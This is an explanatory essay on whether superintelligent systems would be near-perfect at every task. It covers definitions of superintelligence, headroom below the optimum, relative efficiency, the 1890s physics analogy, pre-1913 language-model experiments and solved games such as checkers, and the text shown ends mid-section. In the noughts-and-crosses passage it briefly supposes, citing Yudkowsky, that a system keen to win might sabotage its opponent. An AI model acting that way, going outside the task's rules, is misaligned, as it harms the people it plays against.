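# Would superintelligent systems be near-perfect at every task?

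## What it would mean to be near-perfect at every task

A superintelligent system, in the usual sense, is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. People who discuss such systems often also picture them as about as good as possible at everything, able to see every useful move and draw every available inference, with nothing left to learn. Critics answer that a system far above humans would still do better at some tasks than at others, would keep improving with experience, and would never reach a final level of ability. They often point to physics, which looked nearly finished before 1905 but turned out not to be.

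The idea that superintelligent systems would be near-perfect at every task conflates three claims. The first is that a system would be about equally good at every task, with no areas of marked weakness. The second is that it would be near-perfect, meaning that on each task it would come close to the best result any system could reach with the same information and resources. The third is that there is a level of general ability beyond which no improvement is possible.

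A student who earns a B in every subject, and does slightly better each year, has uniform ability without being near-perfect or at a peak. A decathlete could be at a peak without being uniform or near-perfect. Sprinting and shot-putting reward different bodies, so there is presumably a highest total that a human body could score across the ten events. A decathlete who reached it would still lose to specialists in most events, and by quite different margins. Near-perfection does not require a final peak. A program may make almost the best possible use of its computer, but a computer a thousand times as large may well allow a better result, which would give the program room to improve again.

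Near-perfection is harder to distinguish from uniformity. A system that comes close to the best possible result on every task is uniform when measured against that result. It would look very uneven when measured against people, because they are already close to the best possible result on some tasks and far from it on others. A system that is near-perfect at nine tasks in ten and poor at the rest is not uniform by either measure.

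### What the definitions ask for

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that such a machine could design better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In Good's account, later machines would therefore surpass the first ultraintelligent one, and one of the ethical problems he lists is whether people should dismantle it once it becomes obsolete.

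The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and wording. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is far cleverer than even the most gifted people in almost every field. He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote the version from his 2014 book, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

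In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since made such groups the standard for "artificial superintelligence", which they define as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. To make this standard concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system has to beat that group reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the technology because better tools make people more capable. Otherwise, in the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the task.

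Each of these definitions sets a minimum based on human performance, and none refers to the best possible result. Genewein and colleagues treat the theoretical maximum separately and represent it with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run. Even AIXI has only the highest average reward over all computable environments and is not the best agent in every one. They say that the abilities of a real system may be "jagged", strong in some places and weak in others. They also say that a superintelligence would not be omniscient or omnipotent, because the speed of light, the energy cost of computation, the imprecision of measurements and the existence of problems that no computer can solve would all constrain it.

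One well-known definition of superintelligence uses the word "optimal". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, grades performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal, where optimal means that doing better is impossible. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines a superintelligence as a system that is either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The optimal option covers domains such as noughts and crosses, in which nobody can be strongly superhuman because people already play as well as the rules permit. In other domains, the definition requires only a significant margin over all humans. Yudkowsky also warns against taking too much comfort from limits, because a limit can be very high. A supernova's temperature, for example, is finite but extremely high.

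### The optimum and the room below it

How far a system is from perfect depends on what it has to work with. A doctor who knows only a patient's temperature cannot diagnose as well as one who also has a blood test, and it would be odd to call the difference a lack of skill. So the optimum has to be relative to information and resources. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected score that any possible system could reach on a task, given certain information and certain resources (time, computing power, energy, the number of attempts), and let $V(S)$ be the expected score of a particular system $S$ under the same conditions. The headroom of $S$ on that task is the difference:

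$$H(S) = V^* - V(S)$$

A near-perfect system is one whose headroom is small on every task. The scores are expected scores, or averages over many attempts, because a weak performer can beat an expert once by luck. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are surely right that no finite entity could succeed at all possible goals in all possible environments, but this does not count against near-perfection in this sense, because a goal that no possible system can reach adds nothing to any system's headroom.

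Three small tasks show how much headroom can vary. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, which the players can fill in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and an attentive adult soon learns never to lose. Two players who make no mistakes always draw. If the score is the result that a player can guarantee against any opponent, the optimum is a draw. The adult already achieves that, so the headroom is zero and a superintelligent system could only match the adult. Yudkowsky remarks that a system that badly wanted to win might sabotage its opponent, but then it would be playing a different game, one that allows moves outside the nine squares.

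The second task is to call a fair coin before someone tosses it. Suppose a player calls heads with probability $q$. The chance of being right is

$$q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ is. A toddler, a statistician and a superintelligent system all score 50% in the long run, and all three are optimal. Here the headroom is zero even though everyone is wrong half the time, so frequent errors are no proof of headroom. If the player could first measure the speed and spin of the coin in flight, the optimum would go up, since that is a task with more information. Better measurement has its limits too. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article by a group that studies the future of AI, traces some uncertainty to thermal noise and quantum effects, which can grow until they make large-scale motion unpredictable for any intelligence, however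 high.

Chess is unlike both. Nobody knows what result perfect play leads to from the opening position, so nobody can state the optimum. But it is at least as high as the play of the best existing program, and the best programs are far above the best humans. So a world champion has a lot of headroom, but we don't know how much the best program has. The optimum also depends on the resources available. With unlimited time to calculate, it is perfect play, but with ten seconds on a laptop, it is the best that any possible program could manage, which may fall well short of perfect play.

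"Better than humans at everything" can therefore mean at least as good on every task and better wherever humans have left room for improvement, since no system can do strictly better than humans at noughts and crosses or the coin. This still leaves open how much of that room the system has used. Suppose the best human scores 20 on some task and the optimum is 95. A system that scores 40 has doubled the human result but is still 55 points below the optimum.

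A system that is superior at every task need not be superior by the same margin in each. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which takes several separate skills. One player can be better than another by being superior in every one of them. The margin might be small in one skill and large in another.

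Comparing systems is harder when none is ahead on every task, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it becomes arbitrary. They imagine someone who sorts all cognitive tasks into types, gives each type a weight, measures a system on all of them and combines the results into one score, such as 3.56. Another set of types and weights, about as plausible, would give a very different score, and no fact settles which is right. This argument doesn't affect the claim that one system is at least as good as another on every task, since that comparison needs no weights. It is a problem for the idea that *general* ability has a final peak. If two systems each beat the other at something, which one has more general ability depends on the weights, and so may the location of the peak.

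Headroom, the gap between human performance and the best possible, matters to forecasts of AI progress. If people are already near the optimum on the tasks that count, progress must stop soon after machines pass them. Otherwise, a stop at that point would need another cause, and Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* opens with the question of how much more capable than humans AI systems can become. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) allows that their capability may have an upper limit, either conceptual or practical.

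### Relative efficiency

Yudkowsky replaces perfection with a more careful claim in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He calls an agent efficient relative to an observer, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict.

For beliefs, the observer can see no bias in the agent's estimates. Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but nobody should expect to know beforehand that it will guess 10% too high, because the system could follow any reasoning that reveals the overestimate and would correct it. If $x$ is the true value and $a$ the agent's estimate, the observer's expectation of $x - a$ has to be zero. The error can be any size, as long as the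 observer can't predict its direction.

For actions, efficiency means that the agent's strategy serves the agent's own goals at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of. Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligence will do X, and a listener sees that Y would serve its goals better. The listener should conclude that the system will probably not do X. If it does X anyway, either Y has a hidden flaw or X is better than it looks. The system may not do Y either, because there may be an even better option that neither person has thought of. An efficient agent therefore does at least as well as the best human idea, but it can still fall short of the optimum by any amount.

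This idea is modeled on the stock market. Prices of heavily traded shares are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say which of them will move by 10% over the next month. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, introduces the term "relative efficiency" to distinguish this property from perfect efficiency. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. He is efficient relative to most players, so they should doubt their own analysis when one of his moves looks bad to them. But he may make losing moves against the chess program Stockfish, so he is not efficient relative to it.

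Relative efficiency is a weaker claim than near-perfection, but still a strong one. Yudkowsky calls an agent simply "efficient" when it is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain. A system that outperformed human experts overall in virtually every field, but was prone to one kind of blunder that people could predict, would meet Bostrom's definition but fail Yudkowsky's test. Relative efficiency therefore includes part of the uniformity claim, since no domain may contain a weakness that people can find and predict. Arbital applies the test to companies and concludes that they fail it. A firm's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because many traders had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake but could not profit from correcting it.

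One commenter below the entry offers a short proof that a superintelligent system would pass. The commenter assumes that the system corrects every bias it knows about, and that it is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own estimates. If a human could predict one of those errors, the system could predict it too, and would already have removed it. The weak step is inferring that a system better at predicting errors can predict every error that a human can. A forecaster with a better overall record may still miss something that a worse one catches. The proof works only if the system is better in every case, which is close to what the commenter is trying to prove.

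Another commenter doubts that the property matters much, because most arguments about superintelligence concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and neither the danger nor the economic value changes in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. The respondent concedes that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do, but argues that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power, citing market prices and game-playing programs as precedents. Both precedents come from narrow domains where mistakes quickly lead to obvious losses, which is not true of much of what a general system would have to do.

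## Physics before relativity and quantum mechanics

A mistake about the basic laws of nature may harm nobody for a very long time, unlike a bad trade or chess move, which soon does. Isaac Newton published his laws of motion and gravitation in 1687, and for two centuries they passed almost every test by astronomers and engineers. Then, in the first three decades of the twentieth century, physicists replaced them at the foundations with relativity, which matters most at high speeds and in strong gravity, and quantum mechanics, which governs atoms and light. It is only partly true that the physicists of the 1890s were sure they had nearly finished, though discussions of superintelligence that mention this history usually say so.

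### What physicists said in the 1890s

Physicists had good grounds for confidence. During the nineteenth century they brought light, heat, electricity, magnetism and gravitation together under the single concept of energy, as an essay in The Hedgehog Review (2016) recounts. Albert Michelson had made some of the most precise optical measurements of the time. At the opening of a new physics laboratory in Chicago in 1894, he said that it was never safe to deny that physics had more marvels in store, but that most of its "grand underlying principles" seemed to be firmly in place. He added that an eminent physicist, whom he did not name, expected future truths to be found in the sixth decimal place of measurements.

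In *How Did 1900s Physicists Misjudge the Completeness of Physics?*, a physics forum thread, one contributor suggests that the remark about decimals could be prescient, since very fine measurement can show that a law is wrong. Michelson, however, did not expect that. In a 1903 book, he wrote that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws, and that apparent exceptions would almost surely lead to additional facts rather than overthrow a law.

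Max Planck, whose work later started quantum theory, told a similar story. In 1874, he asked the Munich professor Philipp von Jolly whether he should study physics. Jolly described an almost complete science, in which there might still be a speck of dust or a bubble to examine in some corner. Planck told this story in 1924, long after he had become famous for work that proved Jolly wrong, so hindsight may have shaped the wording.

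The most famous remark, that there was "nothing new to be discovered in physics now", is probably not genuine. Many books attribute it to Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the time, in 1900. Today in Science History looked for a printed source and found none, and it notes that Walter Isaacson couldn't find one either when he wrote his biography of Einstein. OpenMind also concludes that Kelvin never announced the death of physics. Big Think's *In 1894, physics seemed complete. Then Kelvin spotted 2 looming “clouds”* describes his real view as the opposite.

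In a lecture in April 1900, Kelvin said that two clouds hung over the theory that heat and light are forms of motion. The first was how the Earth could move through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light waves, without any detectable effect. The second concerned how molecules share out their energy. Popular accounts usually replace the second with the problem of radiation from hot bodies. In *Kelvin clouds*, Passon examined thirteen popular and textbook accounts of the lecture and found something inaccurate in every one.

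The cloud over molecules is the more damaging one for the idea that physics was nearly complete. Theory required every independent way in which a molecule can store energy to receive an equal share. If there are $f$ such ways, the ratio of a gas's two specific heats (the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure and at constant volume) should be

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{2}{f}$$

For air, the measured ratio is about 1.40, which gives $f = 5$. But the light that gases emit showed that molecules could vibrate in many more ways than this value allows, each of which should have raised $f$ and lowered the ratio toward 1. A single extra vibration would lower it to 1.29, so theory and measurement disagreed in the first decimal place at the time Michelson was speaking of the sixth.

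It is hard to say how common the belief that physics was complete was. The evidence consists of a few remarks by eminent people, one of whom was quoting an unnamed person. Between 1895 and 1897, physicists discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and they eagerly studied all three. Some physicists thought the foundations of their field were secure, but there is much less reason to think that the profession as a whole expected to run out of work.

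### The size of the discrepancies

Michelson himself had helped to produce the first of Kelvin's clouds. In 1887 he and the chemist Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles and brought them back together, so that they formed a pattern of bright and dark bands. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed $v$, light should take slightly longer to travel out and back along the direction of motion than across it. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the two arms, so the pattern should shift by a number of bands equal to

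$$\Delta N \approx \frac{2L}{\lambda}\,\frac{v^2}{c^2}$$

Mirrors folded the light path to an effective length $L$ of 11 metres, and the light's wavelength $\lambda$ was about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ metres. The Earth moves round the Sun at a speed $v$ of 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light $c$, so $v^2/c^2$ is 10⁻⁸ and the shift should have been about 0.4 of a band. Michelson and Morley concluded that any real shift was less than a twentieth of that. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by supposing that moving objects shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. In 1905 Einstein derived the same shrinkage from new assumptions about space and time, without any ether.

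The problem of hot bodies has the same root as Kelvin's problem with molecules. A black body is an object that absorbs all the light that reaches it, and when it is hot it glows with a spectrum that depends only on its temperature. If every possible vibration of light inside a furnace received an equal share of energy, the total would be infinite, because there is no limit to how fast light can vibrate. Planck's formula of 1900 avoids this, and it matched new measurements that the best earlier formula had failed to fit at long wavelengths. The ratio of the equal-shares result to Planck's is

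$$\frac{e^x - 1}{x}, \qquad x = \frac{h\nu}{kT}$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency, $T$ the temperature, $k$ Boltzmann's constant and $h$ the new constant that Planck introduced. Take a furnace at 1,500 kelvin. For infrared light with a wavelength of a tenth of a millimetre, $x$ is about 0.1 and the old rule is only 5% too high. For green light, $x$ is about 19 and the old rule is too high by a factor of 11 million. Someone who only had instruments for long wavelengths might have thought that the theory needed a small correction.

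Mercury is the case in which the old theory looks best. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the sky, by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers could explain all but about 43 of these. The explained share was

$$\frac{5600 - 43}{5600} \approx 99.2\%$$

But this percentage depends on what one divides by. About 5,025 of the 5,600 arcseconds appear only because the Earth's axis slowly swings round, which moves the astronomers' reference point. The orbit itself turns by about 575 arcseconds, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury, and 43 is 7.5% of that. Mercury also goes round the Sun 415 times in a century, covering about 538 million arcseconds, and 43 is less than a ten-millionth of that. The same discrepancy therefore makes Newton's theory 92.5%, 99.2% or more than 99.99999%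 accurate, and none of these figures measures how much of the theory has to change.

In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune close to the predicted position. When he found that Mercury's orbit was also irregular, he reasonably proposed another unknown planet, called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would produce the right motion if it fell off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. Either explanation would have left Newton's theory of gravity almost unchanged.

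The explanation that survived was general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. It gives an additional turn per orbit of

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1 - e^2)}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $a$ half the long axis of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits make 43. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that Einstein adjusted nothing to get this number. But astronomers had known the answer for decades, and physicists wanted a real prediction. The theory supplied one, that starlight passing the Sun should bend by twice the Newtonian amount, and British astronomers checked it during an eclipse in 1919. Einstein had gained 43 arcseconds and had changed what physicists meant by space,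 time and gravity.

### The argument about superintelligence

Applied to AI, the history becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Physics in the 1890s answered nearly all the questions that physicists put to it, and very accurately.
2. That success did not show them how much lay beyond those questions.
3. A superintelligent system would also have to judge its own progress by the questions that it knew how to ask.
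4. So even an almost perfect record would not show that the system was close to a final peak.

The conclusion is only that a good record is poor evidence for a peak, and there may still be one. It doesn't bear on uniformity, although physics in the 1890s was also very uneven. A theory that could predict eclipses to within seconds could not explain the specific heats of gases.

That unevenness also weakens the claim that physics had answered nearly all its questions. It had answered nearly all the ones Michelson had in mind, but it could not explain why each chemical element gives off its own set of colours or what keeps the Sun hot. A physicist who had listed all the field's questions in 1894 and honestly marked which were answered would not have arrived at 99%. So the history is partly about eminent people who judged their field by the subjects it understood best, and a superintelligent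 system might not repeat that mistake.

Kelvin's work on the Sun supports the argument better than the remarks about completeness do. According to the National Academies' account of his life, he estimated in the 1850s how much heat the Sun gives off each second and reasoned that it must either be using up a store of energy or receiving a supply from somewhere. The largest source he knew of was gravity, which releases heat as matter falls together, and by the end of his life he put the Sun's age at a few tens of millions of years. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, more than a hundred times his estimate. Kelvin had not reasoned badly. He had even allowed that nature might contain unknown sources of energy, and the Sun runs on one of them, nuclear fusion. His estimate may have been close to the best anyone could have defended with the information he had.

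Some older successes also hid how much people had yet to understand. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, point out that Maya astronomers and the builders of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared calculator, could predict eclipses very well without any concept of gravity. They add that Ptolemy's and Ibn al-Haytham's accounts of how light bends gave good numbers despite resting on false ideas about vision.

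Sometimes, though, scientists can tell how much they have left to discover. After Henry Moseley's work with X-rays in 1913 and 1914, chemists could number the elements and see that exactly seven were missing between hydrogen and uranium. They found all seven by 1945, and no others in that range. They could tell what was missing because they had a theory that counted the possible cases, although the list still grew past uranium as physicists made heavier elements. So success can show what remains to be found when somebody has a good reason to think that the list of questions is complete, which Michelson did not have.

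A superintelligent system might have one for some fields and lack it for others. It would also know this history. Physicists today do not think their work is finished, because general relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together in extreme conditions such as the centre of a black hole. A more capable system would presumably notice more such conflicts, but it could not measure how far it was from discoveries that no known conflict points to.

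### Old tasks and new tasks

Newton's theory was already near-perfect at most of its tasks in the 1890s, and relativity did little to improve its results on them. For an object moving as fast as the Earth orbits the Sun, the relativistic correction to its kinetic energy is less than one part in a hundred million. Engineers still rightly use Newtonian mechanics to design bridges.

Most of the practical gains came from tasks nobody had in 1894. Shalyt and colleagues count stimulated emission and the band theory of semiconductors among the new laws of twentieth-century physics. Lasers work by stimulated emission, in which one particle of light causes an atom to give off another just like it. Band theory explains how electrons move through materials such as silicon, and it underlies the transistor. It makes little sense to rate the physicists of 1894 at designing transistors, because nobody could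 have described the task to them.

Satellite navigation shows how a negligible correction can come to matter. A clock on a GPS satellite runs slow by about 7 microseconds a day because of its speed and fast by about 45 microseconds because gravity is weaker at its height, so it gains about 38 microseconds a day overall. That is too little to affect a railway timetable, but a GPS receiver works out its position from the travel time of radio signals, and light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds. The correction became important when people needed clocks accurate to a few billionths of a second.

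"Near-perfect at every task" can mean two things. A system might be near-perfect at every task that anyone, itself included, can describe today. It would still have room to improve, because its own discoveries would make new tasks possible, and it might start out poor at those. Or it might be near-perfect at all tasks, including those nobody has thought of. The physics case gives no reason to doubt that a system could reach the weaker standard, but it suggests that success on known tasks cannot show that a system meets the stronger one.

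One could object to using the case even for this. The physicists of 1925 were no cleverer than those of 1894, but they had better instruments and the results of thirty more years of work. Nobody would say that human intelligence had been far from its peak and had then moved closer. On this view, the episode shows how knowledge grew and is not evidence about a peak in ability.

The strength of the objection depends on whether the physicists of the 1890s could have done better with the information they had. If relativity needed new measurements, they were about as good as their information allowed, and the case shows only that information is a limit. If they could have worked it out from existing results, they had headroom in reasoning and did not know it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, uses general relativity as his example of a discovery made with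 scarce data. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports his argument that Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and that a proposed planet, Vulcan, seemed to explain it. Einstein started from a thought experiment in which a person in free fall feels no weight. If Zahavy is right, much of the headroom in physics was in reasoning, at least for this one theory.

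### Language models that stop before Einstein

Researchers have begun to look for experimental evidence on this. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

An ordinary model is useless for this purpose because its training data includes the later discoveries. Asking it to pretend not to know them does not work. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that modern models told to write as people of the past did not do so convincingly, and some of their answers explained what nobody yet knew in 1914. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge.

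Disguising the question does not work for relativity either. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the evidence, for example Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether. Over 60 trials on three historical and two invented cases, it was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% without them, where guessing would give 50%. But it got relativity right every time, even without the names, because the factor $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called.

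Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on material written before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. According to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, the model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea. It failed in most attempts, and usually imitated the phrasing of old books without any sign that it understood the physics. The thought experiment was also a generous hint, since according to Zahavy, coming up with it was the hard part.

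The largest model of this sort in early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. That cut-off is too late for a test on relativity, but they tested the model on something else that was new to it, writing programs in the modern language Python after seeing a few examples. It managed some one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its best result, it was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

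Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, chose a cut-off date that suits Hassabis's question better. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. They tested its language understanding, and also tested it on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to see whether any later material had slipped into its training text. Such leaks are a serious problem. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War despite its cut-off. If such a model produced general relativity, sceptics would first want to check its training text for misdated physics books.

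For now, failure is even harder to interpret than success would be, because the models are so weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly offer four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. GPT-1900, a model of pre-1900 text, scored 23.9%, TypewriterLM 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. A small modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 51.6%. We would not expect a student who has to guess at school science to invent relativity, so we could not conclude much about physics from the student's failure.

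The training text is part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Journals of the Royal Society make up just 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although some of the books in it are also scientific. Both talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text, while Planck and Einstein wrote their main papers in German. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be a fairer test, but it would still be far less capable than a superintelligent system.

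An experiment on simulated planets avoids the problem of old text. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model many artificial solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws and looked for signs that it had worked out the law of gravity. 张 reports that the model did learn something, but produced a different wrong law for each solar system. A machine, like a person, can fit orbits without knowing why they have that shape.

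Language models can do more than repeat what people already know. Physicists at Harvard, Cambridge and Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study had a conjecture about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, but could not prove it. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), a public version of ChatGPT proposed the answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand. This result, from early 2026, is hard to reconcile with the claim in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* that language models, because they depend on their training text, cannot write about breakthroughs that have yet to happen.

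But Andrew Strominger, the Harvard physicist who brought the problem, had picked it because he could state it clearly, whereas relativity began with a question that nobody had stated. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They name contributions by AI to the first two but put only a question mark under frameworks. Similarly, Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that one could come up with the assumptions. He attributes this to the lack of a body and of physical experience. His argument is about present language models and gives no reason why a later kind of system could not do it.

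The same contrast appears in tests of AI on physics. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, in The News International, reports that a Yale-led team reviewed 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on physics benchmarks and found that only 12 contained real physics errors. Most of the other faults lay in the questions, the reference answers or the grading. On the questions that survived the audit, the best scores reached 94%. John Sous, one of the team, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says that interesting physics begins when somebody meets something confusing and builds a model to explain it. The 94% score is comparable to the 99.2% figure for Mercury because it covers only questions that already have answers.

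### Whether physics could end

Physicists were wrong to think in 1894 that they had the final laws, but that one episode doesn't show that there are no final laws or that discovery never stops. Stephen Hawking thought in 1980 that a complete theory of the basic laws might arrive by the end of the century. Steven Weinberg, who shared a Nobel Prize for uniting two of the fundamental forces, argued in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992) that each answer to "why?" leads to simpler and more general principles, and that such chains of explanation may well end.

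Physicists are still proposing new fundamental theories. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity in empty space, developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the theory gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinities, and that it reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. Reactions were mixed, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Agreement with known results would put the theory where general relativity was in 1915, when Einstein showed that it explained Mercury's orbit. Like all such candidates, according to Science 2.0, it would still have to be tested against data that nobody has yet collected.

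Hawking later changed his mind about a final theory. In a 2002 lecture he cited a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and can be listed by a mechanical procedure, then some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from it. Hawking thought physics might be incomplete in a similar way, because physicists and their theories are part of the world they describe. He said he was now glad that the search would never end.

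Gödel's theorem is a poor argument against a final theory of physics, because a system can have complete laws and still raise endless questions. The Game of Life, a simple program in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours, has complete rules that fit in a few lines. Yet no general procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. The theorem is a better argument against the idea that a final theory would leave nothing to discover. Weinberg himself did not think a final theory would end science, because it would not explain how turbulence or the brain works.

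Others expect knowledge to grow forever. In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, Horgan (2026) quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought there would always be new information and new worlds to explore, and groups him with fellow physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that knowledge has no bounds and that people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow them to solve. Horgan, who wrote *The End of Science* (1996), disagrees. He thinks that even an all-powerful computer at the end of time could not explain why anything exists. He says the idea came from a drug trip in 1981 and acknowledges that he may be wrong. Even if he is right, one unanswerable question would not stop a system from improving at everything else.

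Deutsch's view conflicts with both sides of the dispute about superintelligence. He denies that there is a final peak and that any mind could be inherently beyond human understanding. He argues that people can already understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory, and that they can add to both with computers. On this view, a superintelligent system could be a million times faster than a physicist and make discoveries that would have taken people centuries, but it would still be doing the same kind of work as Einstein, and just as much would remain to be discovered.

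## Checkers, poker and chess: games with a known or bounded best result

The rules of a board game settle which positions are possible and which final positions count as wins, so a best achievable result exists whether or not anyone knows it. In physics, no one had a list of what there was to find, so nobody could have told Michelson how much was left to discover. For a few games, researchers have worked out the best result, so they can measure how much a program could still improve instead of guessing.

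### What it means to solve a game

Solving a game means finding out what happens when neither player makes a mistake, and some solutions are more thorough than others. An ultra-weak solution gives the result but no way of achieving it. The usual example is Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board and a draw is impossible. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could put a stone anywhere and follow that strategy from the next turn on, since an extra stone never does any harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy, although nobody knows what it is on large boards.

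A weak solution includes a strategy that secures the result from the opening position against any opponent. A strong solution gives the result and the best move in every position that can arise, even after both players have blundered. An adult who never loses at noughts and crosses has a weak solution, but a strong one would also require knowing the best move in positions that sensible players never reach.

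### Checkers and Othello

In 1989 a team at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook, a program meant to challenge the world champion at checkers (draughts on an 8 × 8 board). The champion, Marion Tinsley, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook in 1992 and withdrew from a rematch in 1994 because he was ill. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human, but it was not perfect. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues did not announce a weak solution to the game until eleven years later, in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007).

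Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, so the team worked from both ends. They first solved every position with one piece on the board, then those with two, and so on up to ten, using the earlier results to work out each new one. This produced a database of 39 trillion positions. They then searched forward from the opening for lines of play that led into the database. They could skip most of the game in this search because once they knew one reply secured a draw, they didn't have to examine the others. If each position has $b$ possible moves and a search looks $d$ moves ahead, there are about $b^d$ positions to consider, but this method, called alpha-beta search, examines only about $b^{d/2}$ of them at best. With ten moves per position and a depth of twenty, that is ten billion positions instead of a hundred billion billion.

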